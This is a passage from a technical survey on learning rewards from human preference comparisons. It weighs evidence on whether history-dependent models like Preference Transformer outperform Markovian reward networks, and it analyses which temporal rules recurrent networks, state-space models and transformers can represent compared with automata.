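and this G replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as before. If r̂ₜ ignores the history and all the weights are equal, the model reduces to the ordinary one, apart from a constant factor that the rewards can absorb.

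This model can represent the preference for trajectory A over trajectory B in the key-and-treasure example in two ways. In the first, the rewards depend on the agent's history. Suppose all four steps have weight 1/4, and r̂ is 20 in the treasure room if the agent has already visited the key room, and 0 otherwise. Then A scores 5 and B scores 0, so the predicted preference for A is 0.993.

Alternatively, suppose r̂ is 10 in the treasure room with or without the key, and the weights are 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. The treasure comes last in A and second in B, so A scores 5, B scores 1.67, and the predicted preference for A is 0.97. This version also fits the judge's answer, but its rewards are Markovian, and an agent trained on r̂ without the weights would never learn to fetch the key. A good fit to order-dependent labels therefore doesn't guarantee a history-dependent reward.

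### Results with human labels

Kim and colleagues tested the model on twelve datasets of simulated robots. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. In the locomotion tasks, a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker has to move forward. In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm lifts a cube or puts a can in a bin.

The agents learned offline, using only recorded trajectories. The reward model assigned a reward to every recorded step, and the Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) algorithm used these rewards to train a policy. Kim and colleagues provided the preferences themselves. For each dataset, they compared between 100 and 1,000 pairs of three-second clips and could call a tie. Most datasets took them ten minutes or less.

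They compared the transformer with two other reward models. One was a small Markovian network that scores each step separately, and the other was the LSTM with the skip connection from Early and colleagues, with layers twice the size. Both add up the rewards with equal weights. The table shows the trained agents' scores on the benchmarks' own measures. For AntMaze and locomotion, a random agent scores 0 and an expert 100. For manipulation, the score is the percentage of successful attempts. Each average covers four datasets with eight training runs each.

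| Task group | Markovian network | LSTM | Transformer | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| Locomotion | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
| Manipulation | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |

The transformer has the best average of the three reward models in every group, and in locomotion it nearly matches the true task reward. Kim and colleagues also watched pairs of anonymised AntMaze trajectories from the trained agents, and more often preferred the ones from agents trained with the transformer.

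The LSTM's scores are a first reason to doubt that memory explains the difference. If the Markovian network did badly because it had no memory, the LSTM should have closed much of the gap. It closed 4 of the 29 points on AntMaze and 9 of the 21 in locomotion, and it did worse than the Markovian network in manipulation. This is weak evidence, though, because an LSTM may be hard to train on a few hundred comparisons.

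The locomotion result also depends heavily on one dataset, hopper-medium-replay, which contains everything a half-trained hopper did while it was learning. The Markovian network scored 11.56 on this dataset and the transformer scored 84.54. On the other three locomotion datasets, the Markovian network averaged 79.4 and the transformer averaged 83.5. The Markovian network's score on hopper-medium-replay also had a standard deviation of 30 across runs, so it may have failed completely in most runs and done well in a few.

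### A task that needs memory

Kim and colleagues also trained a hopper to do a double backflip in a single jump, the only task in their paper that clearly requires memory. A snapshot of a hopper in mid-air doesn't show how many turns it has completed since take-off, unless the simulator lets the recorded angle continue past 360 degrees. Earlier projects, including one by Christiano and colleagues, had taught single backflips with Markovian rewards.

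Unlike in the main experiments, the agent practised in the simulator while it learned. The judges gave 100 comparisons in each of three rounds, and the transformer had three layers instead of one. The hopper learned the double backflip, but an agent with a Markovian reward model did not. Kim and colleagues also show a triple backflip. The evidence is qualitative, consisting of videos and a series of frames, with no success rates and no comparison with an LSTM.

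### Labels with no history in them

A more systematic test replaces the human judges with a script that always picks the segment with the higher total task reward. Kim and colleagues note that such labels fit the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The labels don't depend on memory, uneven weighting or mood. If the transformer did better only because human judgements depend on history, its lead should disappear with these labels.

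On AntMaze, the transformer keeps most of its lead over the Markovian network when scripted labels replace human ones, with the lead falling from 29 points to 24. With scripted labels, the transformer averages 50.00, the LSTM 38.97 and the Markovian network 26.31.

A bug in AntMaze complicates this result. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, point out that the goal changes between episodes in the recorded data but stays in one place when the trained agents are tested. When they varied the test goals too, even the scores of IQL with the true task reward fell from between 55 and 66 to below 15. If the recorded rewards follow the changing goal, the scripted labels do depend on something missing from the state. A model with memory could then guess the goal from the direction the ant has been walking.

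The hopper task has no hidden goal, and its reward combines forward speed, a bonus for staying upright and a penalty for effort, each of which depends on a single step. With scripted labels, the transformer scored 94.19 on hopper-medium-replay and the Markovian network scored 62.77. On hopper-medium-expert, which mixes expert and mediocre behaviour, the transformer scored 39.14 and the Markovian network 80.00. Either model can therefore lead by 30 or 40 points even when the labels don't depend on history.

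Averaged over the four locomotion datasets, the transformer's lead shrinks from 21 points with human labels to half a point with scripted labels, where the LSTM does best, with 85.56. These averages depend mostly on the two hopper datasets, where scores vary widely, so they provide little evidence that people's judgements of locomotion contain something that only the transformer can use.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer succeeds with scripted labels because it uses the history to produce a better-shaped reward. RUDDER similarly moved the reward for a delayed outcome back to the decision that caused it. On this explanation, history makes the reward easier to learn from, although the preference itself doesn't depend on history. That would be useful, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned a temporal rule.

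### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Kim and colleagues found that their own labels often disagreed with the scripted ones. In one AntMaze pair, the script ranked the ant closer to the goal higher, although that ant had flipped over. They conclude that people consider the context of the behaviour, which the script leaves out. But this context need not involve history. An ant's orientation is part of its current state, so a Markovian reward can penalise being upside down.

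Most of the labelling instructions in Preference Transformer use criteria that can be scored one step at a time. Judges are told to prefer the hopper that travels further, and distance is speed added up over time. They are also told to mark down a walker that is about to fall, which is visible from its posture and speed. A few criteria need several steps, such as whether the ant is wandering or the walker is using only one leg.

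In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues explain such judgements without any memory. They propose that people judge how good the decisions in a segment were, instead of how much reward it collected. Let V*(s) be the total reward that the best possible policy would earn from state s onwards. In an environment without randomness, the regret of a segment is

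regret = V*(first state) − (rewards in the segment + V*(last state)).

Regret is the reward the agent lost by acting less than perfectly. The probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of regret(B) − regret(A).

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so V* is −5 at the start. In one segment, it takes two steps towards the goal. It collects −2 and ends three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another segment, it takes two steps in the wrong direction. It again collects −2 but ends seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The summed-reward model predicts that a judge would be indifferent between the two segments, while the regret model predicts that the judge would prefer the first with probability 0.98.

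In another of their examples, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the car hits it. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first segment has the higher total reward, because the scrape lowers the reward and the crash comes after the clip ends. Most people would still prefer the second.

When outcomes are partly random, Knox and colleagues measure each decision by its advantage,

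A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

where Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. The regret of a segment is minus the sum of the advantages of its steps. Buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision by this measure, even if the ticket wins.

Each advantage in the regret formula depends on a single state and action, so a Markovian network in the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula can reproduce regret-based preferences exactly by learning A* in place of the reward. If people judge by regret, their labels will differ from a script's even if modelling them requires no memory, so the disagreement that Kim and colleagues found is not evidence for history-dependent preferences. Regret also does not explain why the transformer did better, since a Markovian network could fit the same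 labels.

The regret model has theoretical and experimental support. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret would determine a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They show that comparisons based on summed reward don't guarantee this, for example when the segments are only one step long. In a grid world without randomness, regret predicted people's comparisons better than summed reward did and led to policies that better matched people's wishes. The model assumes that judges can recognise a good decision, which is less likely for people who don't know the task well.

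### A better-tuned Markovian network

Poor training could also explain the Markovian network's low scores. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, trained their own Markovian network on Kim and colleagues' human labels for the eight locomotion and manipulation datasets, again with IQL. They compared its scores with the transformer's published ones. The last column shows their second Markovian method, inverse preference learning (IPL). Their results are averages over five runs.

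| Dataset | Markovian network (Kim) | Markovian network (Hejna and Sadigh) | Transformer (Kim) | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.56 | 70.20 | 84.54 | 73.57 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 57.75 | 103.0 | 68.96 | 74.52 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 72.07 | 68.79 | 71.27 | 59.92 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.3 | 109.1 | 110.1 | 108.5 |
| Lift, one skilled operator | 84.75 | 98.84 | 91.75 | 97.60 |
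| Lift, six operators | 91.00 | 90.04 | 86.75 | 87.20 |
| Can, one skilled operator | 68.00 | 76.40 | 69.67 | 74.80 |
| Can, six operators | 47.50 | 53.60 | 50.50 | 57.60 |
| Average | 67.6 | 83.7 | 79.2 | 79.2 |

The new Markovian network beat the transformer's published score on five of the eight datasets and had a higher average score. Most of its improvement over the old network came from the two hopper datasets. Hejna and Sadigh attribute the improvement to careful tuning and a form of data augmentation.

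The augmentation cuts shorter pieces out of the two segments in a comparison and trains on them with the original label. A Markovian model can score such a piece without knowing what came before it, but Hejna and Sadigh note that the technique doesn't work for history-dependent models. If the cut leaves only the last two steps of trajectory A, for example, the visit to the key room is gone, and the model learns to reward the treasure without it. The augmentation thus gives the Markovian network an advantage because it lacks memory, though the advantage seems modest. In tests with IPL, the augmentation added between 1 and 4 points on each of four datasets.

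The comparison isn't entirely fair to the transformer, which might also have improved with more tuning. The new Markovian network was still unreliable on hopper-medium-replay, with a standard deviation of 35. Hejna and Sadigh also did not test AntMaze, where the transformer's lead was largest.

IPL removes the reward network altogether. IQL and similar algorithms already learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after action a in state s. For a given policy, this function determines the reward:

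r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the next state).

Hejna and Sadigh put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit Q directly to the human comparisons. Adding the same constant to every reward changes Q but none of the predicted comparisons, so the values can grow without limit during training. A penalty on large rewards prevents this. When they removed it, the score on hopper-medium-replay fell from 73.57 to 10.41.

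IPL matches Preference Transformer's average even though the reward it implies is Markovian. IPL also uses far fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Hejna and Sadigh count about 280,000 for IPL, 350,000 for the method with a Markovian reward network and 2.9 million for Preference Transformer. The models that Kim and colleagues compared therefore also differ in size. At least on these eight datasets, the labels don't seem to require a large model or one with memory.

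### Crowd workers and other learning algorithms

Kim and colleagues were experts judging their own experiments. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons from about 100 paid crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. They showed the workers five examples that experts had labelled and explained, and discarded the work of those who did badly on check questions. In a trial of this procedure on a driving task, 98% of the workers' labels agreed with expert labels.

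They then trained a Markovian network and a transformer similar to Kim and colleagues'. With IQL, the two score almost the same on AntMaze (55.94 for the Markovian network and 56.12 for the transformer), and the Markovian network leads in locomotion, 73.29 to 69.09. With Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a different offline algorithm, the transformer leads on AntMaze, 50.14 to 37.06.

Yuan and colleagues also used scripted labels, a third algorithm (TD3BC) and a group of robot-hand tasks. The next table shows the transformer's average score minus the Markovian network's in each case. They ran each experiment only three times.

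| Tasks | Algorithm | Crowd labels | Scripted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | IQL | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| AntMaze | CQL | +13.1 | +16.3 |
| AntMaze | TD3BC | +1.7 | −6.8 |
| Locomotion | IQL | −4.2 | −3.8 |
| Locomotion | CQL | +5.5 | +1.2 |
| Locomotion | TD3BC | +19.9 | −11.5 |
| Robot hand | IQL | +4.8 | +1.9 |
| Robot hand | CQL | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| Robot hand | TD3BC | +3.8 | +2.8 |

With crowd labels, the transformer is ahead in eight of the nine rows, though often by little. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it picks out key events as people do. But with the same labels, the size of its lead depends heavily on the algorithm that trains the agent. If the Markovian network failed on AntMaze because it couldn't represent what the workers wanted, it should also have failed with IQL. And the transformer's largest lead on AntMaze, with CQL, is slightly larger when the labels come from a script.

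The table does hint that history matters. In seven of the nine rows, the transformer does better relative to the Markovian network with crowd labels than with scripted ones. Human judgements may therefore contain something that the transformer can use and the Markovian network can't. This could be history, or that some moments count more than others. With three runs per experiment, the difference between label types could also be chance.

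The scores are also an indirect measure of a reward model. On the robot-hand tasks, CQL averages only 2.1 with the true task reward but 40 or more with every learned reward. CQL happens to learn better from the learned rewards, which can't describe the task better than the reward that defines it.

### A claim from 2026

Some recent work has nevertheless strengthened the case for history-dependent models. In May 2026, *PrefMoE* compared a Markovian network with two transformer models. One was PrefMMT, a successor to Preference Transformer that processes states and actions in separate streams, and the other was a new model that blends four such transformers. The labels for AntMaze and locomotion came from Yuan and colleagues' crowd workers, and the agents were trained with IQL.

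| Task group | Markovian network | PrefMMT | Blend of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 25.6 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Locomotion | 60.7 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Manipulation | 62.7 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

The paper attributes the Markovian network's failure on AntMaze to a structural limitation: the network scores single steps, but whether a step is good depends on the ant's whole path. The starkest case is a large-maze dataset, where the Markovian network scored 6.4 and the two transformer models scored 36.8 and 44.8. But on the same dataset, also with crowd labels and IQL, Yuan and colleagues' Markovian network scored 49.86, more than either transformer. A structural limitation would have limited that network too.

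The transformer's lead probably does not come from tolerating noisy labels better. When *PrefMoE* varied the number of crowd workers supplying the labels from 10 to 100, PrefMMT's locomotion scores fell more steeply than the Markovian network's. Blending several transformers largely removed this weakness.

### Six results on one dataset

All of these studies include Hopper-medium-replay, which accounts for most of the transformer's original lead in locomotion. Every score below comes from agents trained with IQL on human labels, either Kim and colleagues' own or the crowd workers'. Figures after ± are standard deviations.

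| Study | Labels | Markovian network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Experts | 11.56 ± 30.27 | 84.54 ± 4.07 |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Experts | 70.20 ± 35.0 | |
| An and colleagues | Experts | | 59.7 ± 25.8 |
| Rajaram and colleagues | Experts | | 74.48 ± 21.3 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Crowd | 87.1 | 22.65 |
| *PrefMoE* | Crowd | 27.5 ± 4.5 | 78.6 ± 3.2 (PrefMMT) |

The two studies with crowd labels reach opposite conclusions, each by more than 50 points. An and colleagues used the official Preference Transformer code and got a score 25 points below the published one, with much more variation between runs. These differences must come from details of training, since the task and the type of label are the same.

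*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) also retrained Preference Transformer, with eight runs per dataset, and then flipped a tenth of the labels at random to see how much the errors would hurt. The score on hopper-medium-replay rose from 74.48 to 86.31. Wrong labels are unlikely to help, so a 12-point difference on this dataset could probably arise by chance.

Rajaram and colleagues also measured the step-by-step correlation between the transformer's rewards and the true task reward. It was 0.04 and −0.09 on the two hopper datasets, and 0.34 and 0.50 on the two walker datasets. On hopper-medium-expert, where the correlation was −0.09, agents trained on the transformer's rewards still scored higher (89.64) than those trained on the true reward (80.82).

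RUDDER's rewards for trajectory A (1, 0, 0, 0) and the reward machine's (0, 0, 0, 1) give the same return but have a correlation of −⅓, so a low correlation is not necessarily a fault. But the result means that a high final score is poor evidence that a model has recovered what the judges wanted. An and colleagues found a more worrying problem in a closely related transformer that predicts preferences directly. Without an extra term in the training loss, its predictions could change sharply between two segments that overlapped almost completely and that no person could have told apart.

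### Isolating the effect of memory

Kim and colleagues did not test which part of their model was responsible for its scores. One test could keep the transformer's size, training and step weights, but compute each reward r̂ₜ from step t alone. If the agents did equally well, history in the rewards could not have caused the scores. Another test could keep the history but weight every step equally. Judging by the spread in the hopper results, either test would need many more than eight runs per dataset.

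It would also need a task in which the order of events matters to the judges. Franka Kitchen comes closest among the benchmarks in these studies. A robot arm has to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a light and open a cabinet, in that order. An and colleagues labelled 100 pairs of segments for each of two kitchen datasets, preferring the segment in which the robot completed more of these tasks in the right order. The state of the kitchen shows which tasks are finished but not which came first, so a judge who applies this rule strictly has to remember the order.

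On these labels, Preference Transformer scored 48.0 and 40.2 in An and colleagues' experiments, and 53.3 and 59.5 in Rajaram and colleagues' experiments. The true task reward gave scores in the same range, 50.6 and 58.8 in the first study and 54.0 and 44.9 in the second. Neither study trained a Markovian reward network on the same labels, so it is unclear whether the transformer's memory contributed to its scores.

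## Which temporal requirements can these networks represent, compared with automata?

Benchmark scores could not show whether memory caused Preference Transformer's gains. We can use mathematics to answer the narrower question of whether any setting of a network's weights makes it follow a given temporal rule. If no such setting exists, more data and better tuning cannot help. Even if one exists, training may not find it, so experiments are needed to check whether it does.

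### Rules as sets of strings

Theorists reduce a trajectory to a string with one symbol per step, such as k for a step at the key, t for a step at the treasure and n for any other step. The strings that satisfy a rule form a language, and a network recognises that language if it correctly classifies every string, however long, as satisfying the rule or not.

A language is regular if some finite automaton recognises it. Regular expressions, which are patterns built from single symbols, describe exactly the same languages. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) defines four ways to build a larger pattern: put one pattern after another, allow either of two, take the complement (every string that does not match), or apply the star, which repeats a pattern any number of times. A language is star-free if some pattern without the star describes it.

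Some patterns written with a star can be rewritten without one. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) gives the example (ab)\*, which means zero or more repetitions of ab. If a and b are the only symbols, these are the strings that don't start with b, don't end with a, and never contain aa or bb. That description uses complements instead of a star, so the language is star-free. The same can't be done for (aa)\*, the strings of a's with even length.

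Five examples show the range of temporal requirements. In the fourth, a ball is under one of five cups, and the agent may swap two cups at each step. The state counts are for automata that only accept or reject.

| Requirement | Automaton states | Star-free? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the treasure after the key | 3 | Yes |
| Serve food only with clean hands | 3 | Yes |
| Leave the switch as you found it | 2 | No |
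| Return the ball to where it started | 5 | No |
| Spend more time in zone A than in zone B | No finite number | No |

The switch needs the fewest states, but many networks that can represent the first two rules cannot represent this one.

### Why LTLf matches the star-free languages

Engineers often write temporal rules in linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, use a version that looks backwards from the current step. It combines "and", "or" and "not" with three temporal operators:

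- Y φ: φ was true at the previous step.
- P φ: φ is true now or was true at some earlier step.
- φ S ψ, read "φ since ψ": ψ is true now or was true at some earlier step, and φ has been true at every step after that.

The treasure rule is P(t and P k). In the food example, the agent's hands are clean when "(not touching dirt) S washing" is true.

First-order logic links LTLf to the star-free languages. Its formulas describe the order of steps, as in "there is a step x at the key and a later step y at the treasure". To translate a star-free pattern into such a formula, one pattern following another becomes "there is a step where the first part ends and the second begins", a choice becomes "or", and a complement becomes "not". The star has no general translation because it may need any number of dividing points, and each formula can include only a fixed number. As Yang and colleagues recount,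 McNaughton and Papert proved in 1971 that first-order logic with order defines exactly the star-free languages, and Kamp showed in 1968 that linear temporal logic is equally expressive.

### Leave the switch as you found it

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, describe a world with a single light switch, where the symbol 1 flips the switch and 0 does nothing. The switch ends up as the agent found it if the number of flips is even. Determining whether that number is even is called the parity problem. An automaton solves it with two states, "as found" and "changed", and moves from one to the other at every flip.

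No LTLf formula can do this. The since operator shows why, because its value follows the rule

φ S ψ now = ψ now, or (φ now and φ S ψ at the previous step).

φ S ψ is a one-bit memory. It turns on when ψ is true, turns off when φ and ψ are both false, and otherwise keeps its value, so no input always reverses it. If the agent presses the switch at every step, the basic facts are the same each time. Once φ and ψ have stopped changing, φ S ψ, Y φ and P φ stop changing too. Applying this from the innermost parts of a formula outwards shows that every formula settles on one answer after enough presses, even though the correct answer keeps alternating.

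The difficulty depends on what the record contains. If each step shows the switch's position, the rule becomes "the switch is on at the end if and only if it was on at the start", which LTLf can express. Early and colleagues found a similar contrast in their control experiments with a memoryless network.

Whether a formula can require an even number of presses also depends on length. With at most 100 presses, the formula can list the permitted totals: exactly 0, exactly 2, and so on up to 100. That takes 51 alternatives, some with operators nested about 100 deep, and the formula wrongly rejects a sequence of 102 presses.

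### Recurrent networks can copy any finite automaton

A recurrent network can follow the switch with one hidden number. Let p be 1 when the agent presses the switch and 0 otherwise, and compute

new h = ReLU(h − p) + ReLU(p − h).

Without a press, h stays as it is. A press turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.

The same idea works for any automaton. Each automaton state q has a hidden number h_q, which is 1 when the automaton is in that state, and each event e has an input xₑ, which is 1 when the event occurs. Both are 0 otherwise. ReLU(h_q + xₑ − 1) is then 1 only if the automaton is in state q and event e occurs. Each new hidden number is the sum of these quantities over all the state-event pairs that lead to its state. For the ball and cups, five states and ten possible swaps give 50 such quantities. All the values are exactly 0 or 1, so errors don't build up over a long trajectory. Hahn notes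 in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) that LSTMs have the same ability.

### State-space models have a more restricted memory

State-space models are recurrent networks with a simpler update, which lets a computer process many steps in parallel. The update is

new h = A(x) × h + b(x),

where x is the current input, h is a list of numbers and A(x) is a matrix. An LSTM's gates depend on both the input and the previous hidden state, but here A and b depend at most on the input. In the best-known recent design, Mamba, A is also diagonal with no negative entries. Each hidden number then evolves separately, as new h = g × h + b with g at least 0.

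Such a model can represent every LTLf rule. Alsmann and colleagues build such a model for a formula by giving each part of the formula its own hidden number. For φ S ψ, the model sets g to 1 while φ is true, which preserves the number, and to 0 when φ is false.

But these models cannot track the switch if they store numbers with a fixed number of digits. If the agent presses at every step, g and b stay the same. With g = 0.5 and b = 1, for example, h goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. Because g isn't negative, h can only move in one direction or stay the same, and with limited digits it must eventually stop changing. Alsmann and colleagues use this argument to prove that no such model recognises (aa)\*, whatever its training data.

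A negative g lets h track parity, meaning whether the number of presses is odd or even. If a press sets g = −1 and b = 1, the update is new h = 1 − h, which alternates between 0 and 1. *M²RNN* (2026) lists Mamba and Gated DeltaNet among the designs that typically lack such negative values (technically, negative eigenvalues) and so cannot solve parity.

An older design, S4, uses the same matrix A at every step. Alsmann and colleagues show that a model of this general kind can count steps in cycles of m by rotating a marker through m positions, which lets it check whether an episode has even length. They suspect, but have not proved, that it cannot represent the since operator at fixed precision.

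Tracking the ball under the cups is harder still. Merrill and colleagues prove that S4 and Mamba with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for arbitrarily many swaps unless the problem classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, and most theorists believe they are different. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, roughly those that split into a fixed number of rounds of parallel work. Earlier results place transformers in TC⁰, and Merrill and colleagues show that S4 and Mamba belong there too, even if the number of digits they compute with grows slowly with the length of the input. Tracking the ball is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so solving it within TC⁰ would make the two classes the same.

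A matrix with nonzero off-diagonal entries also solves this problem. Let h be five numbers, with a 1 for the cup that hides the ball and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying h by a suitable matrix exchanges two of its entries, which represents swapping two cups. A diagonal matrix cannot move a value from one entry to another. *Yggdrasil* (2026) cites a general result that a linear recurrence can recognise every regular language if its matrices are products of certain reflections.

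### Attention needs a source of order

A transformer has no running memory, so it needs some other way to tell which event came first. Without a positional encoding (a code for each step's place in the sequence) or a mask that hides later steps, it has none. In one attention layer, the output at position t is

Σᵢ exp(score(xₜ, xᵢ)) v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(score(xₜ, xᵢ)),

where both sums run over all steps, the score depends only on the contents of the two steps, and v is the information that attention collects. Reordering the other steps only reorders the terms of the sums. The output at t is unchanged, and the same is then true after any number of layers.

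Suppose trajectories A and B from the key-and-treasure example both end with an extra step in which the agent waits in the hall. They still contain the same steps in a different order, but now share the same last step. A model that makes its prediction at that step must give both trajectories the same return, whatever its weights.

ARES, the reward-shaping method of Holmes and Chi, has this limitation by default because its transformer receives the steps without information about their order. The code includes a positional encoding, but Holmes and Chi switch it off in all their experiments. They advise anyone with a non-Markovian reward to switch it on and enlarge the transformer. The default is reasonable for their test tasks, where the delayed return is a sum of ordinary rewards.

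ARES uses a mask but has only one attention layer. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) point out in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a mask makes no difference in a one-layer transformer that answers at the last position, because that position already has access to every other step. With two layers, a mask alone is enough for the treasure rule. The first layer computes, at each treasure step, whether a key came earlier. The second computes, at the last step, whether this was true of any treasure step.

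### What a mask makes possible

Exactly what a masked transformer can represent depends on seemingly minor details. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists positional encodings, the type of attention, the number of layers and numerical precision among the assumptions that change the results.

Yang and colleagues study transformers with hard attention, in which each step takes information from exactly one earlier step, the one with the highest score. Without positional encoding, these transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, so they can represent the same rules as LTLf. The since operator requires only one such lookup. For example, to check whether the agent's hands are clean, the model finds the most recent step at which the agent either washed or touched dirt. The hands are clean if that step was a wash.

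Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over many steps. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, study these transformers with fixed precision, no positional encoding and attention only to earlier steps. They prove that such transformers can represent exactly the rules that can be written with only one temporal operator, a strict form of P that covers earlier steps but not the current one. Equivalently, these are the rules whose automaton never returns to a state it has left. The treasure rule qualifies, because its automaton moves from "no key" to "has the key" to "done". The clean-hands rule does not, because the agent can wash, touch dirt and wash again any number of times.

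Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) find in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* that this limit depends on how a computer rounds. Soft attention divides a sum of weighted values by the sum of the weights. If the computer keeps three significant digits and the sum of the weights has reached 1,000, adding a weight of 1 leaves that sum unchanged but can still change the sum of weighted values from 0 to 1. Li and Cotterell's result holds if the model ignores such steps. If it doesn't, and the computer adds from left to right, the model can store information and later overwrite it. It can then represent every rule that can be written in LTLf, provided that the rest of the network can compute any function it needs.

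The next table puts these results together. Every transformer in it has a mask.

| Attention | Assumptions | Rules it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Earlier steps only, no positional encoding | All rules of LTLf |
| Hard | Earlier steps and the current one, no positional encoding | Only LTLf rules that ignore how often a step repeats |
| Hard | Earlier steps only, repeating positional encoding | LTLf rules plus tests such as "is this an even-numbered step?" |
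| Soft | Earlier steps only, fixed precision, idealised rounding, no positional encoding | LTLf rules that need only the strict form of P |
| Soft | Fixed precision, left-to-right rounding, no positional encoding | All rules of LTLf |

The second row would be a serious restriction for a reward model, because such a transformer could not distinguish one step on a landing pad from 50 in a row.

None of these transformers can track the switch's state. With the repeating encoding in the third row, a transformer can test whether the number of steps is even, but not whether the number of presses is even, because the encoding doesn't depend on what the agent does.

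Preference Transformer falls outside the table because it uses soft attention with a learned code for each time step. Over a segment of 100 steps, attention could use these codes to score later events much higher and so find the latest wash or touch of dirt. The model can therefore represent the clean-hands rule, at least for segments of that length.

### Parity on long trajectories

Transformers can solve parity with suitable positional encodings and enough precision, but not easily. Soft attention computes an average, so changing one step out of n typically changes the result by about 1/n. Hahn showed that a transformer's answers therefore become less confident as inputs get longer if flipping a single symbol changes the correct answer, as flipping any symbol does in parity.

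This would directly weaken the preferences predicted by a reward model trained on comparisons. Suppose that, for 10-step trajectories, the model scores leaving the switch as found 5 points higher than leaving it changed, and that this gap is inversely proportional to trajectory length. The gap falls to 0.5 at 100 steps and 0.05 at 1,000, so the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring the correct trajectory falls from 0.993 to 0.62 and then to 0.51. The model still ranks the two correctly, which is enough for recognition, but at 1,000 steps it predicts almost no preference between them.

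Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer that solves parity with perfect accuracy. They also restored its confidence with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the numbers in a layer and can enlarge a small difference. However, their positional encoding for step i is i/n, which requires the total length n in advance. When a reward model scores an agent during an episode, the episode's total length is usually still unknown.

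Kozachinskiy and Steifer removed this requirement in 2025 with a three-layer transformer, but their design works only without a mask, because every step must attend to all the others. In 2026, Kozachinskiy and colleagues constructed a four-layer transformer that works with or without a mask. It uses ordinary soft attention, a positional encoding that doesn't depend on the total length, and no layer normalisation.

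They also proved that one layer is never enough to compute parity. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of positions where changing the symbol would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For parity, this equals the input length n, since adding or removing any one press switches the total between odd and even. For a one-layer transformer, it grows no faster than √n, apart from logarithmic factors. Two layers are enough under less realistic assumptions, such as Chiang and Cholak's encoding.

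### Spend more time in zone A than in zone B

No finite automaton can check this requirement for trajectories of every length. Suppose one with N states could. Among the N + 1 trajectories that spend 0, 1, 2, ..., N steps in zone A, two must leave the automaton in the same state. These two have m and n steps, with m < n. If both then spend m steps in zone B, the one with n steps in A satisfies the requirement and the other doesn't. But the automaton must give both the same answer, because it was in the same state before the steps in B and those steps were identical.

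If no episode lasts longer than 100 steps, about 100 states are enough, one for each lead that the remaining steps could still overturn. The product state space is then about 100 times the size of the original.

An LSTM needs only one memory cell to compare the number of steps spent in A and B. With its input and forget gates at 1, the cell adds 1 for each step in A and subtracts 1 for each step in B, so its sign shows which count is larger. This works for every episode length only if the number of digits can grow. Alsmann and colleagues make the same point about state-space models, which can compare counts if their precision grows with the logarithm of the length but not if it is fixed. A network on a real computer has finitely many possible states, so it is technically a very large finite automaton. In practice, a standard 32-bit floating-point number can count up in ones to 16,777,216,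 far more steps than a normal episode has. A 16-bit one stops at 2,048, which a long episode could reach.

Transformers can easily represent this rule too. Attention with equal weights can average a value of 1 for each step in A, −1 for each step in B and 0 for everything else. The average is positive exactly when the agent has spent more time in A. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give nearly the same construction for checking whether more than half of a string's symbols are 1s. One layer is enough, and it doesn't need the order of the steps, so even ARES's default transformer can do this. As with parity, the margin may shrink as the trajectory grows, because a lead of one step in 1,000 gives an average of only 0.001.

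### What changes when the output is a reward

The theorems concern yes-or-no answers about strings of symbols. Reward models take raw states as input and output real numbers, which makes some rules easier to represent and others harder.

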